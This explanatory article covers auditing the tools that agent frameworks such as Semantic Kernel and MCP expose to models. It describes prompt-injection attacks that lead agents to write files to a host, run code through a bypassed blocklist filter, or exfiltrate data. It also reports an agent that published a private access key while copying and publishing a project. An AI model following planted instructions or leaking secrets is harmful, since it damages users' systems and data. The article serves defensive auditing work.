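# Auditing which tools and capabilities an agent framework exposes to a model

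## What decides which tools a model can call?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in other software, such as searching a database, editing files or sending mail. The model itself only takes in and produces text. An *agent framework* is a software library that connects the model to *tools*, which are functions the model can ask the framework to run. LangChain and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel are two widely used frameworks. Auditing an agent's tools means finding out which functions the model can cause to run, with which inputs and to what effect, and comparing this with what the developers or operators meant to allow.

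The comparison often finds a difference. A developer may have marked the wrong function as a tool, a plugin may have added its own tools, an outside server may have changed the tools it offers, or a library update may have altered a function nobody was watching. Usually no single document lists what the model can reach, because that depends on the function's author, the framework's maintainers, the tool server's operator, and the administrator who issued the login the system runs under, and these people may never have spoken to each other.

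### One tool call from start to finish

Microsoft's documentation page *Function calling with chat completion* explains tool calls in Semantic Kernel using the example of an agent that orders pizza. The developer writes ordinary functions to fetch the menu, add a pizza to the cart, and check out. Above each function meant for the model, the developer places a *code annotation*, a marker in the source code, which in C# is `[KernelFunction]`. Semantic Kernel describes only the annotated functions to the model, so a developer can hide helper functions by leaving them unannotated.

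When the program runs, Semantic Kernel scans the code for the marker and reads the names and parameters of the marked functions, as Microsoft (2024) explained in a post for developers. It uses these to build a *tool definition*, which is all the information the model receives about a tool: its name, description and *input schema*, a machine-readable list of the parameters and the values each accepts. LangChain works in much the same way. According to its documentation, it uses the function's docstring (the explanatory text that programmers write at the top of a function) as the description by default, and the type declarations define the input schema.

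In the definition for adding a pizza, small choices in the code determine what the model can control. The size parameter accepts only Small, Medium and Large because the developer declared it as a closed list, while the special instructions accept any text. The definition omits the cart's identifier because the function fetches it from an internal service, so the model can't choose whose cart it fills. If the developer had made the identifier a parameter, the framework would have described it to the model along with the others, without requiring anyone's approval.

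With each request, the framework sends the model these definitions and the conversation so far. The model returns either a message for the user or one or more function calls. A function call is only structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. The framework extracts these, runs the matching function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop continues until the model returns an ordinary message or the framework reaches its limit on rounds.

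The model never runs a tool itself. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) call the part that does the interpreter, and note that it is a regular, deterministic program. An audit depends on this because nobody can list in advance everything a language model might write, but a person can read the interpreter's code and list the functions it can find.

### Tools on a separate server

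In the pizza shop, one developer controls the functions, the annotations and the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, divides that control. It is a shared protocol that agent applications use to discover and call tools on separate programs, called *MCP servers*, which may run on the user's own machine or on somebody else's. The *client* is the agent application, or the part of it that connects to servers and passes on tool calls. Use has grown quickly. The project's July 2026 release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main official libraries.

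Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the two main messages between client and server. The client sends `tools/list`, and the server replies with its tool definitions. The specification's example has one tool, `get_weather`, with one text parameter for the location. When the model produces a call to that tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the name and arguments, the server runs the code, and the client passes the result to the model. The cycle is the same as in the pizza shop example, but the server's operator now decides which functions to offer, writes their descriptions and schemas, and can revise all of these without changing the agent's code.

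The specification allows the list of tools to change over time. If a server supports change notices, the specification recommends, but does not require, that it send one to the clients that have asked for them when its tools change. The notice doesn't include what changed, so the client must fetch the list again to find out. The application's developers decide whether it then asks anyone for fresh approval.

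The list may also depend on the caller, because a server may return only the tools that the caller's login permits. This is sensible access control, but it means an auditor's account may get a longer or shorter list than the agent's. Tool names don't reliably identify tools across servers either. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the specification recommends that clients tell them apart, for instance with a prefix. It warns against using the server's name for this, because two servers may share a name.

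Servers can attach labels to their tools that describe how the tools behave. The specification calls these tool annotations, but they are called *behaviour hints* here to distinguish them from the code annotations that developers write. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post from March 2026, reviews the four in use. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool interacts with an open world of outside parties. If a server omits the hints, the client should by default assume that the tool writes, may be destructive, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and interacts with outside parties. A client might use the hints to skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool and to show a warning before a destructive one.

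The protocol does not check that the hints are true, so a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when the hints were still a proposal, asking how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It does not define what makes a server trusted, and according to the same blog post, most clients in practice trust any server that has been installed. Hints are therefore useful to an auditor mainly as claims to test. Guaranteeing that a tool cannot send data out requires network controls or a sandbox, which restricts what a running program can access.

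### What stateless operation changed

MCP names its revisions by date. The current one, 2026-07-28, made the protocol stateless, and Model Context Protocol's list of later changes has only minor items so far. Previously, a client and a server opened with a handshake, and a session could then link their later messages. Now every request carries its own protocol version and client details, and the server need not remember anything about the connection (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The aim was to let any copy of a server answer any request, so that operators can spread the load over many machines.

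A new request, `server/discover`, now provides the server information that the handshake used to provide. Every server must implement it, but clients don't have to send it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the reply gives the versions a server supports, its identity and its broad features, such as whether it has tools. The tools themselves are still listed only by `tools/list`, so an auditor needs that request to build an inventory. The server's identity is self-reported, and clients should not rely on it for security decisions.

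The new rules make tool lists more reproducible. A list must not vary between connections or as a side effect of earlier requests. Two callers with the same authorisation who ask at the same moment should get the same tools, and a server should return them in the same order each time, which makes it easier to compare lists from different days.

A client's list of tools may now be out of date by design, because each list arrives with a period, in milliseconds, during which the client may treat it as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) states that this period is a hint, not a guarantee, and that the server may change its tools before it ends. A change notice cancels the stored copy at once, but only clients that have subscribed to such notices receive them. Other clients can keep giving the model old definitions until the period runs out. Servers may also deliver long lists in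 pages, each with its own period. If the tools change while a client is fetching pages, the client may see duplicates or gaps, which it can fix by starting again from the first page.

The revision also lets an input schema use any keyword from the 2020 version of the JSON Schema standard, including references and combinations of alternatives. Schemas can therefore be more exact than before, but they can also be harder to read. A reviewer may have to resolve several layers to find out which values a parameter accepts.

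Most servers that researchers can observe have not yet adopted these current rules. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 entries at random from the official MCP registry and sent each listed address one old-style and one new-style opening request, first in October and again in November 2026. In November, the replies showed which generation of the protocol 549 addresses supported without a login. Of those, 400 responded only in the old way. That share had dropped from 80 to 73 per cent in a month, but 62 old-style addresses had become unreachable, so fewer servers upgraded than the drop suggests. An auditor who sends only new-style requests would at present miss most of these servers.

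The same researchers also tested whether the tool list changes with the client. They requested the list twice from each address that showed signs of the new protocol, declaring different client features each time. In November, the tool names matched in all 108 pairs of requests that succeeded. The researchers compared only names, so the tools' schemas could still have differed.

### Four meanings of "capabilities"

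People use the word "capabilities" loosely for what an agent can do, and MCP also uses it as a technical term for the broad features a server declares. An auditor has to separate four things. The *intended set* is the tools and parameter values that the developers or operators meant the model to have. The *advertised set* is the tools and parameters described to the model. The *accepted calls* are those that the framework or server will carry out when they arrive. The *reachable effects* are everything that accepted calls can read, change or send.

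These can differ widely even in a tiny program. Suppose a developer builds a calendar agent with three functions. `list_events` reads appointments, `create_event` adds one, and `delete_event` removes one. The model is supposed to read and add appointments in the user's own calendar. It is not supposed to call `delete_event`, which exists for a nightly clean-up job.

| Meaning | In the calendar agent | Where an auditor finds it |
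|---|---|---|
| Intended set | `list_events` and `create_event`, own calendar only | Design documents, or the developer's memory |
| Advertised set | `list_events` and `create_event`, any calendar | The definitions that the framework sends to the model |
| Accepted calls | `list_events`, `create_event` and `delete_event`, any calendar | The code that looks up functions and checks arguments |
| Reachable effects | Reading, adding and deleting in every calendar the login can open; mail to any address | The functions' code, the login's permissions, the network |

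The first divergence comes from a parameter. The developer has left the marker off `delete_event`, so the model receives two definitions, as planned. But both functions take the name of a calendar as plain text, and the login can also open several colleagues' calendars, so the model can reach those too. Checking only the tool names would not reveal this. The pizza shop avoided the same fault by not giving the model control of the cart's identifier. A tool with no parameters can have a subtler version of the fault. For such tools, the MCP specification recommends a schema that accepts only an empty input, but it also permits a shorter one that accepts any input.

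`delete_event`, by contrast, is callable because the framework in this example looks up whatever name the model returns among all the functions in the program and never checks it against the definitions it sent. If the model returns the name `delete_event`, perhaps because it appeared in an old log the model had read, the function runs. An input schema likewise only describes acceptable values until code checks the arguments against it. MCP requires servers to validate all inputs, and a call to an unknown tool should produce an error. But a server can check a name only against its own tools, so a client that shortens the list before passing it to the model has to enforce the shorter list itself.

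A tool's effects can extend beyond what its description suggests. `create_event` accepts a list of guests, and the calendar service emails each one an invitation containing the event's text. A function that seems only to write to a calendar can therefore send text to any email address. Adam and colleagues give a similar, realistic example of a short tool described as writing content to a file. The code does write the file, but it also reports the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics module, and the description doesn't mention this reporting.

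Combining tools can also have unintended effects, even when each tool works as described. Adam and colleagues observed this with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku. The user asked the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another one, and later to publish the project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The configuration file contained a private access key, and the agent published it with everything else. Inspecting the copying tool or the publishing tool alone could not have revealed a fault.

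If the developer had put the marker on `delete_event` by mistake, the advertised set would have included that tool too. A misplaced annotation of this kind caused a published vulnerability in Semantic Kernel. Developers tend to notice a missing tool quickly because the agent fails at its task. An extra tool doesn't stop the agent from working, so it can sit unused and unnoticed for months.

### Why a surplus tool matters

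In "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated the principle of *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The calendar agent breaks this principle twice, with `delete_event` and with a login that opens other people's calendars.

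The principle is hard to apply to agents because their tasks are seldom fixed in advance. Adam and colleagues favour a "least authority" design, in which each tool receives only the permissions that the user's current intention requires. They explain that fixed rules work badly because pushing changes to GitHub can be right in one conversation and a leak in another, and users soon switch off a blanket ban that gets in their way.

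A second old idea is the *confused deputy*, a program that has permissions from one party and takes instructions from another. Norm Hardy's "The Confused Deputy" (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to determine whose authority it was acting on.

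An agent is in this position nearly all the time. It holds the user's logins, and its instructions arrive as text, mixed with all the other text it processes. In *prompt injection*, an attacker steers the model by planting text in material it reads, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation. The attacker needs no access to the agent. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) count prompt injection among the most widely recognised weaknesses of language models and attribute it to confusion about where instructions begin and end. Behaviour hints do not protect against prompt injection, as the March post from Model Context Protocol acknowledges, because they are fixed labels on a tool and do not make the model ignore planted text.

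Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, describes a "lethal trifecta" of abilities that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The calendar agent has all three, even with only the two tools its developer wanted. `list_events` returns private appointments and invitations written by strangers, and `create_event` sends mail. The risk comes from the combination of tools in a session, so an approval process that examines them one at a time will tend to miss it. A surplus tool can also do harm without an attacker, because the model may call it with the wrong arguments by mistake.

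A system's *attack surface* is the sum of the openings that an attacker could use. In "An Attack Surface Metric" (2011), Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing formally defined it as the subset of a system's resources (its methods, channels and data) that an attacker can use to attack the system. They weighted each resource by the damage it permits relative to the effort of reaching it. For agents, this weighting matters more than the number of tools, because twenty tools that each look up a fact may add less to the attack surface than one tool that runs commands on the machine. According to Model Context Protocol, a single injected instruction can always cause an agent with unrestrained command access to lose data.

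### How flaws enter the public record

Much of what is publicly known about such gaps comes from vulnerability records. The central catalogue is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the American non-profit MITRE launched in 1999. Each entry describes one flaw in one product and lists the affected versions. Software companies and other authorised bodies assign the entries' identifiers, often for their own products. The catalogue therefore records only flaws that somebody found, reported and attributed to a product. If a company gives its own in-house agent a tool it shouldn't have, the mistake usually won't appear there, so the number of CVE entries for agent frameworks is a poor measure of how common the problem is.

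Many entries carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score combines how easily an attacker can use the flaw with how badly a successful attack would harm the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. Ease of use depends on whether the attack works over the network or only on the machine itself, and whether it requires a login or a user's help. Organisations sometimes score the same flaw differently.

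The base score assumes a reasonable worst case across all installations, but a particular installation of an agent framework can differ greatly from that case. A flaw that lets an outsider trigger any registered function is disastrous in an agent that can run commands and nearly harmless in one that can only fetch a pizza menu. The severity for a given organisation depends on which tools its own developers registered, and the catalogue doesn't include that information.

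## How can a framework expose a function by mistake?

Two severe flaws in Semantic Kernel entered the public catalogue in February 2026. Microsoft, whose researchers had found both, published a detailed account in May. One flaw exposed a function to the model that nobody had meant to expose. The other involved a function the developer had meant to expose, but the framework ran one of its inputs as code.

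### A file helper that became a tool

Semantic Kernel groups functions into *plugins*. Its built-in `SessionsPythonPlugin` lets an agent write and run Python code. Running model-written code is risky, so the plugin sends it to a Microsoft cloud service, which runs it in an isolated sandbox with its own file system. The code cannot touch the *host*, the machine on which the agent runs. The plugin also has helper functions that run on the host and upload data to the sandbox or download results from it.

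In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, the download helper `DownloadFileAsync` carried the `[KernelFunction]` annotation by accident, so the framework advertised it to the model with its full input schema. The `localFilePath` parameter sets where on the host the downloaded file is saved. The function did not check this path against a list of permitted folders, so the model could choose any destination. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2026-25592.

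The sandbox worked as designed. It confines the code inside it, but the download helper runs outside it, with the host's permissions, to copy files across the boundary. As long as only the developer's code calls the helper, the developer decides which files it copies and where it saves them. Once the model could call it, the helper became a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. An attacker who planted text in material the agent read could try to have a file created in the sandbox and then saved on the host, in a place from which the operating system would later run it. According to Microsoft, this gave the attacker full control of the host.

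Microsoft also reports a related flaw in the upload function, which copies files in the opposite direction. In both the .NET and Python versions, the function accepted any path on the host without checking it, so a prompt injection could make the agent copy private files, such as login keys, into the sandbox. The fault was that the tool could read every file the agent's process could open. Microsoft does not attribute this flaw to a stray annotation, and an agent that analyses data may well need an upload tool.

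Microsoft fixed this by removing the annotation from the download helper, so that only the developer's own code can call it. Microsoft says this change alone breaks the attack. For developers who do call the function, it also added a check that resolves the path to its full form, since one location can be written in several ways, and then compares it with an allowlist of directories. It gave uploads similar protection. Miggo, a security company, adds that file operations are now off by default. To allow uploads, a developer must switch on `EnableDangerousFileUploads` and list the permitted directories. JDP Security (2026), an outside researcher, disputes that the fix is complete, citing versions 1.47.0 to 1.48.0. Those version numbers fall after the Python fix but before the .NET one.

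For users who could not upgrade at once, the official advice was to write a function invocation filter, which is code that Semantic Kernel runs around each tool call. The filter would check the path in every upload or download call against an allowlist. This limits which calls the system accepts, but the download helper stays in the list of tools advertised to the model, so the model might still try to call it.

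### A search tool that ran its input as code

CVE-2026-26030 was a flaw in the in-memory vector store of Semantic Kernel's Python version. The store keeps records in the program's memory and searches them by similarity of meaning. To demonstrate the flaw, Microsoft's researchers built a hotel-finding agent with a tool called `search_hotels`, which had a parameter for the city. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the tool with that city, and the framework filtered the records by city, then ranked the remaining records by similarity.

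The developer wanted the model to have this tool and to fill in the city. The flaw was in the framework, which inserted the city's name into a short piece of Python code to build the filter, then ran that code. A value that should have been only data could therefore become part of the program. Microsoft compares this to the early days of web applications, when developers passed visitors' input straight into database queries.

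The framework's developers had written a safeguard against this danger. It accepted only one kind of expression, rejected any filter that contained a name on a list of dangerous operations, and ran the rest without Python's usual built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past it because the list was incomplete. They consider such blocklists inherently fragile in a language as flexible as Python, which offers many ways to reach the same operation. In their demonstration, a single prompt started a program on the machine running the agent.

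The repaired version relies mainly on allowlists. A filter can now use only harmless constructs such as comparisons and arithmetic, call only approved functions, and refer by name only to the record being checked. A blocklist still bars attributes that could be used to get from an ordinary value to more powerful parts of the language. For anyone who can't upgrade, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) recommends avoiding the in-memory store in production.

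An attacker could use the flaw only if they could influence what the agent read and the agent had a search tool backed by the in-memory store in its default configuration. Neither condition is unusual for an agent that searches a small collection of documents.

### What a list of tools would have shown

If an auditor had printed the tool definitions that the first agent sent to its model, the list would have included `DownloadFileAsync`, which was not in the intended set, and its parameter for a path on the host. Comparing lists between builds would also have shown when the helper first appeared. The auditor would still have needed to know what the developers intended, because a download function looks natural in a plugin that runs code and produces files. The danger is clear only to someone who knows that the function runs on the host.

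For the hotel finder, the same list would have contained `search_hotels` with a text parameter for the city, as planned. The tool's name, description and schema did not show that the framework would run the city as code. To find that out, someone had to trace the value through the framework's source code to where it was used, or test the tool with unusual inputs. A stricter schema would have helped only if the application could list every acceptable city in advance and the framework enforced that list before building the filter.

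The upload flaw falls between these cases. An auditor would have seen an upload tool with a path parameter, but would have had to read the function's code to learn which paths it accepted. Microsoft's general advice is to treat every parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. An auditor can therefore use the list of advertised parameters to decide where to start reading code.

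### What the advisories recorded

The main facts appear in three documents. Two are the official records, the one for the search flaw and, for the file flaw, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026). The third is GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), a copy of the file flaw's advisory on GitHub, where Microsoft publishes the framework's code.

| | CVE-2026-25592 | CVE-2026-26030 |
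|---|---|---|
| Record published | 6 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 |
| What the model controlled | Where a file went on the host | A search value that the framework ran as code |
| Intended as a tool? | No | Yes |
| First fixed .NET version | 1.71.0 | Record covers Python only |
| First fixed Python version | 1.39.3 | 1.39.4 |
| Score in the official record | 10 | 10 |
| Category in the official record | Path traversal | Code injection |

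The version listed as fixing the file-write flaw changed after publication. Lutra Security's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), a copy of the record as it stood on 6 February, lists 1.70.0. The official record, last updated on 18 February, lists 1.71.0, as does the US government's entry, NIST's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026). A team that upgraded to 1.70.0 on the first day and didn't check again would have stayed on a version now listed as vulnerable.

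Python users could also have missed this flaw, because the record's title and description mention only the .NET version. GitHub's advisory has the same title, but its machine-readable part also lists Python versions before 1.39.3. A separate entry in the Python community's advisory database, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), appeared only on 29 June. The official record could also cause false alarms, because it lists one product, `semantic-kernel`, and marks every version below 1.71.0 as affected without separating the languages. A scanner that compared the numbers literally would keep flagging a Python installation at 1.39.4, even though that version is repaired.

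The severity scores also differ slightly, but not enough to matter in practice. Both official records give 10, but the ratings listed beside that number produce 9.9 under the scoring formula. OSV gives 9.9 for the file flaw, and Microsoft (2026) gives 9.9 for the search flaw in its own entry of 10 March. Microsoft's entry also rates exploitation as unlikely and reports no known attacks. Assessments by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included with both official records, list no exploitation either.

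The catalogue's categories could mislead anyone searching for exposed tools. The official record lists the accidentally exposed helper under path traversal, which covers the unchecked path but not the stray annotation. Microsoft's March entry lists the search flaw under "Exposed Dangerous Method or Function", although the developer exposed that tool on purpose. A search for that category would therefore return the search flaw but not the helper.

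The March entry also describes a different route to the search flaw from the one Microsoft demonstrated in May. In the March entry, the attacker submits a filter to an application that lets users write their own. The hotel finder in the May demonstration didn't let users write filters, since the framework built the filter from the city the model supplied. An operator who read only the March entry could reasonably have concluded that an ordinary chat agent was safe.

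Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* dates the Python release with the fix to 10 February, nine days before the record appeared. Upgrading does not reveal whether someone used the flaw earlier. Microsoft advises operators to work out how long each agent ran a vulnerable version, then check the host's logs from that period for programs the agent's process started unexpectedly and for unusual outbound connections. If anything looks wrong, they should replace every login and key the agent could reach.

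### Who decides that a function is a tool

The stray annotation was a single line in a library that Microsoft maintains, but it could expose a function to the models in other developers' applications. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel to Agent Framework Migration Guide* lists the four steps for exposing a function in Semantic Kernel: annotating the function, putting it in a plugin, adding the plugin to the kernel (the object that holds an application's services and plugins) and passing the kernel to the agent. For a ready-made plugin, the library's author has already taken the first two steps. The application's developer adds the whole plugin and may never see which of its functions are annotated.

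According to Microsoft's *Function Choice Behaviors*, Semantic Kernel by default sends the model all functions from all registered plugins unless the developer narrows the selection. A function's author has to annotate it to make it available, but the application's developer then has to opt out of sending it to the model. A developer who had selected only the code-running function would have kept the download helper from being advertised to the model, even without knowing about the flaw.

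Developers narrow the selection differently in C# and Python. In C#, the developer passes a list of functions, and an empty list gives the model none. In Python, the developer passes filters that include or exclude plugins or functions by name, and an empty list of inclusions has no effect. A developer who passed an empty list in Python, expecting it to switch off all tools as it does in C#, would leave them all on. The documented way to switch them off in Python is a separate setting, `NoneInvoke`.

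An auditor also has to know where to look for the selection of tools, because developers can put it in a prompt template, a configuration file kept apart from the program's main code. One mode, which forces the model to call a tool, sends the tool definitions only with the first request to prevent an endless loop. An auditor who captured only a later request would see no tools, although the model had already been able to choose among them.

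Microsoft's *What is a Plugin?* explains that the annotation also lets a prompt template refer to the function. The developer then decides when the function runs and writes its name into the template. A developer who adds the annotation only for this purpose also exposes the function to the model if the default selection applies. Microsoft has not explained how the annotation came to be on the download helper.

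Semantic Kernel can also build plugins without annotated code, from an MCP server or from an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of the operations that a web service offers. Such descriptions are usually meant for programmers, who choose the operations they need. Under the default selection, the model receives every function that the import creates, so if a description includes an operation for deleting accounts, that operation can become a delete tool that nobody annotated. A kernel can also act as an MCP server and offer its functions to other applications, so a function exposed by mistake can reach those applications too.

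Microsoft's documentation advises developers to import only the plugins they need, in order to lower cost and reduce wrong calls. It cites OpenAI's recommendation of at most 20 tools per request, and ideally no more than ten. Importing fewer plugins also reduces the number of surplus tools, but a plugin imported for one function can still bring in several others.

### What changes in the successor framework

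In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) presented Agent Framework as the successor to Semantic Kernel and to AutoGen, another of its agent libraries. Agent Framework no longer requires the annotation. A developer passes functions to the agent in a list called `tools`, and Microsoft's *Using function tools with an agent* states that any C# method or Python function can become a tool this way. When several functions belong to one class, the examples pass each by name. A function is therefore exposed only if the developer lists it when building the agent, and a marker left inside a library has no effect by itself. Microsoft presents the change as making development simpler and does not mention the vulnerabilities.

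| Route | What makes a function a tool | What the model receives by default |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel, annotated code | The annotation and the registration of its plugin | Every annotated function in every registered plugin |
| Semantic Kernel, imported web service or MCP server | The import | Every imported function |
| Agent Framework | The developer passes it in `tools` | Only the functions passed |

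In Semantic Kernel, an auditor can find the functions that programmers marked by searching the source code for the annotation. In Agent Framework's Python version, the `@tool` marker is optional and only adjusts a tool's name, description and other details. Unmarked functions work equally well, so a search for the marker would miss them. The auditor has to find every place where the program passes in tools, both when it creates the agent and when it runs it, because a developer can supply extra tools for a single run.

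Developers can also convert old tools for use in the new framework. The migration guide describes a method that turns an annotated Semantic Kernel function into an Agent Framework tool. Its example is again a hotel search, but with a different store. The conversion requires version 1.38 or later of the Python package, which includes releases with both flaws. An application that has moved to Agent Framework may therefore still depend on vulnerable Semantic Kernel code.

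Microsoft's Agent Framework can require a person to approve each tool call, but according to Microsoft's reference page for the Python version, it doesn't by default. The tutorial's sample code also turns approval off, with a comment that this keeps the sample short and that production code should require approval. Developers who copy the sample without changing this setting will get a tool that runs without anyone approving its calls.

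### Keeping a parameter from the model

Even when developers must opt in to expose a function, its parameters are generally exposed automatically. Agent Framework, like Semantic Kernel and LangChain, describes every declared parameter to the model unless the developer arranges otherwise. Exposing the function therefore also exposed its `localFilePath` parameter.

A lamp-control plugin that Microsoft uses as a teaching example shows how a function's declaration affects what a model can send to it. In the Java version, the function that changes a lamp takes the lamp's number and whether it should be on. The C# version takes the number and a whole lamp record, with fields for the number, name, on-off state, brightness and colour. The function copies only the last three fields, so a name supplied by the model currently has no effect. If a programmer later made the function save the whole record,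 the model could rename lamps without any change to the parameters.

Developers can withhold a parameter in several ways. One is to have the function look up the value itself, as the pizza shop's function did with the cart's identifier. When the original function can't be changed, Semantic Kernel's documentation suggests wrapping it in a second function with fewer parameters. The model calls the wrapper, and the application fills in the rest, such as the identity of the current user. In the calendar agent, a wrapper around `list_events` could supply the user's own calendar each time, so the model could no longer specify a colleague's.

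In Python, Agent Framework lets the developer supply a value, such as a user's identifier, when starting a run, and passes it to the tool without describing it to the model. Microsoft recommends this for access tokens and other details that the model should neither receive nor provide. The developer can also write the input schema by hand, so that the model receives only what the developer included. A handwritten schema can allow less than the function accepts, but it can also become outdated if someone changes the function without updating the schema.

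Omitting a parameter from a schema, like any other limit set there, works only if the code that handles calls enforces it. That code must discard any value the model returns under the parameter's name or replace it with the application's own. A similar check is needed when an application withholds confidential documents and gives the model only a reference number, as Semantic Kernel's documentation suggests for large or sensitive data. The model doesn't need to see the documents, but it chooses the number, so the function must check that the document belongs to the current user.

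## What do other published vulnerabilities in agent frameworks show?

Semantic Kernel's two flaws came from a stray annotation and from a search value that the framework ran as code. Flaws that other vendors published later in 2026 arose elsewhere, some in the code that carries out tool calls, some in the web interfaces people use to manage agents, and some in tools that passed a parameter to a command line or a network. Listing the tools advertised to the model would have revealed few of these later flaws.

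### Calls that the framework should have refused

In the calendar agent, the framework ran `delete_event` because it never compared the model's call with the tools it had offered. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, had a real flaw of this sort. ADK lets a developer require a person's confirmation before a tool runs. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, when a confirmation arrived, ADK did not check that the tool belonged to the running agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched those in the original call. An attacker who could tamper with the session's history could therefore run tools without authorisation.

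Google scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) links to the fix in the Python version's source code. The missing checks weakened both the division of tools between agents and the approval step. An auditor could have listed every agent's tools correctly and still underestimated what each agent could run.

Amazon fixed a related flaw in AgentCore, its cloud service for running agents. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) reports that a logged-in caller could run an agent's tools directly, without going through the model or the security controls attached to it. The caller could run only the tools that the customer had configured, so customers who had given their agents few tools had limited the possible damage before anyone knew of the flaw. AWS now rejects such requests before they reach the agent. Customers did not have to install anything because AWS runs the service.

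Langflow, an open-source program for building agents and workflows, could give one user's agent a tool connected to another user's server. According to IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to information disclosure*, Langflow kept discovered tools in a shared cache, indexed only by the display name of their MCP server. If two users on the same backend process each connected a server called "CRM" with caching switched on, the second user's agent could use the first user's tool and connection, and return data from the first user's server. If both servers ran the same software, their tool definitions would be identical, so comparing definitions would not reveal the mix-up.

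### Management interfaces left open

Many frameworks come with a web application where developers build agents, connect tool servers and run tests. Anyone who can use this application can change what the agents can do, so its login protects the tool list as much as any check on a single tool call does.

In late October 2026, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed four more flaws in the framework. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that two of them required no account and had severity scores of 9.8. One let attackers bypass the login, and the other let them run code. They affect every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and the only fix is version 1.13.0. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as the fix, so an operator who chose the smaller upgrade stayed exposed.

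Langflow can offer its workflows to other applications as MCP tools. IBM says one of the four flaws can be exploited through the operation that lists MCP tools, which auditors also use to build an inventory. A public module for Metasploit, a widely used security testing toolkit, already cites the login flaw. The module connects to a Langflow server without a login and lists its tools, but does not run anything.

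IBM attributes another of the four to an incomplete fix to Langflow's automatic login. When automatic login is on, Langflow treats every visitor as a superuser without asking for a password. Version 1.12.8 still switched it on by default, although a comment in the code warned that it was only for development. Version 1.13 switches it off. According to The Hacker News, IBM's bulletin doesn't make clear whether servers without automatic login were also vulnerable.

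An earlier bulletin, IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, covers seven flaws, all fixed in version 1.11.0. One involved the settings for local MCP servers, which include the command the client runs to start the server. Langflow did not check that command properly, so a logged-in attacker could run any command on the machine. Another flaw let a logged-in attacker write MCP server settings into the configuration files of code editors on the same machine. The attacker could use this flaw to add tools to a different agent application, even if that application had no flaw of its own.

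Langflow also lets people publish workflows for anyone to use. It used a blocklist to keep components that run code out of these public workflows, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists three agent components that the blocklist missed. Some versions of ADK's server did not require a login for a critical function, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) reports that this let an outsider run code on the server.

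In a development build of AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft interface for trying out agents built with AutoGen, a web page opened by an agent could start programs on the developer's machine. The build had an address for connecting MCP servers that started whatever program the request named. Microsoft found that this address required no login, whichever login method the developer had configured. It accepted only connections that appeared to come from the developer's own machine, which blocked outside websites opened in a person's browser. But if an agent on the same machine browsed the web, the pages it opened could make connections that passed this check.

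The agent in Microsoft's demonstration was meant to summarise web pages and had no tool for starting programs. But its browsing tool could reach any service on the machine that trusted local connections, so its reachable effects included whatever those services could do. An auditor would have had to check what else was running on the computer as well as the agent's code.

Microsoft's maintainers fixed the build by requiring a login for MCP addresses and no longer taking the program's name from the connection request. The vulnerable address never appeared in a release on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, so it affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from source during a certain period. The released package already contained the rule that exempted MCP addresses from the login. The rule had no effect because the package contained no such address, but one added later would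 have been reachable without a login.

### Parameters that reach a shell or an internal network

Amazon's Python library for AgentCore has a function that installs extra packages in the sandbox where an agent runs code. The function placed the package names in a *shell* command, a line of text that the operating system carries out. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) explains that a blocklist meant to catch dangerous names was incomplete, much like the one in Semantic Kernel's search filter. AWS later had to repair the function again, in version 1.18.1. AWS tells developers who can't upgrade not to pass the function any text from a model. If an application must accept package names, it should check them against the package index's strict naming rules. The commands ran inside the sandbox, which limited the harm.

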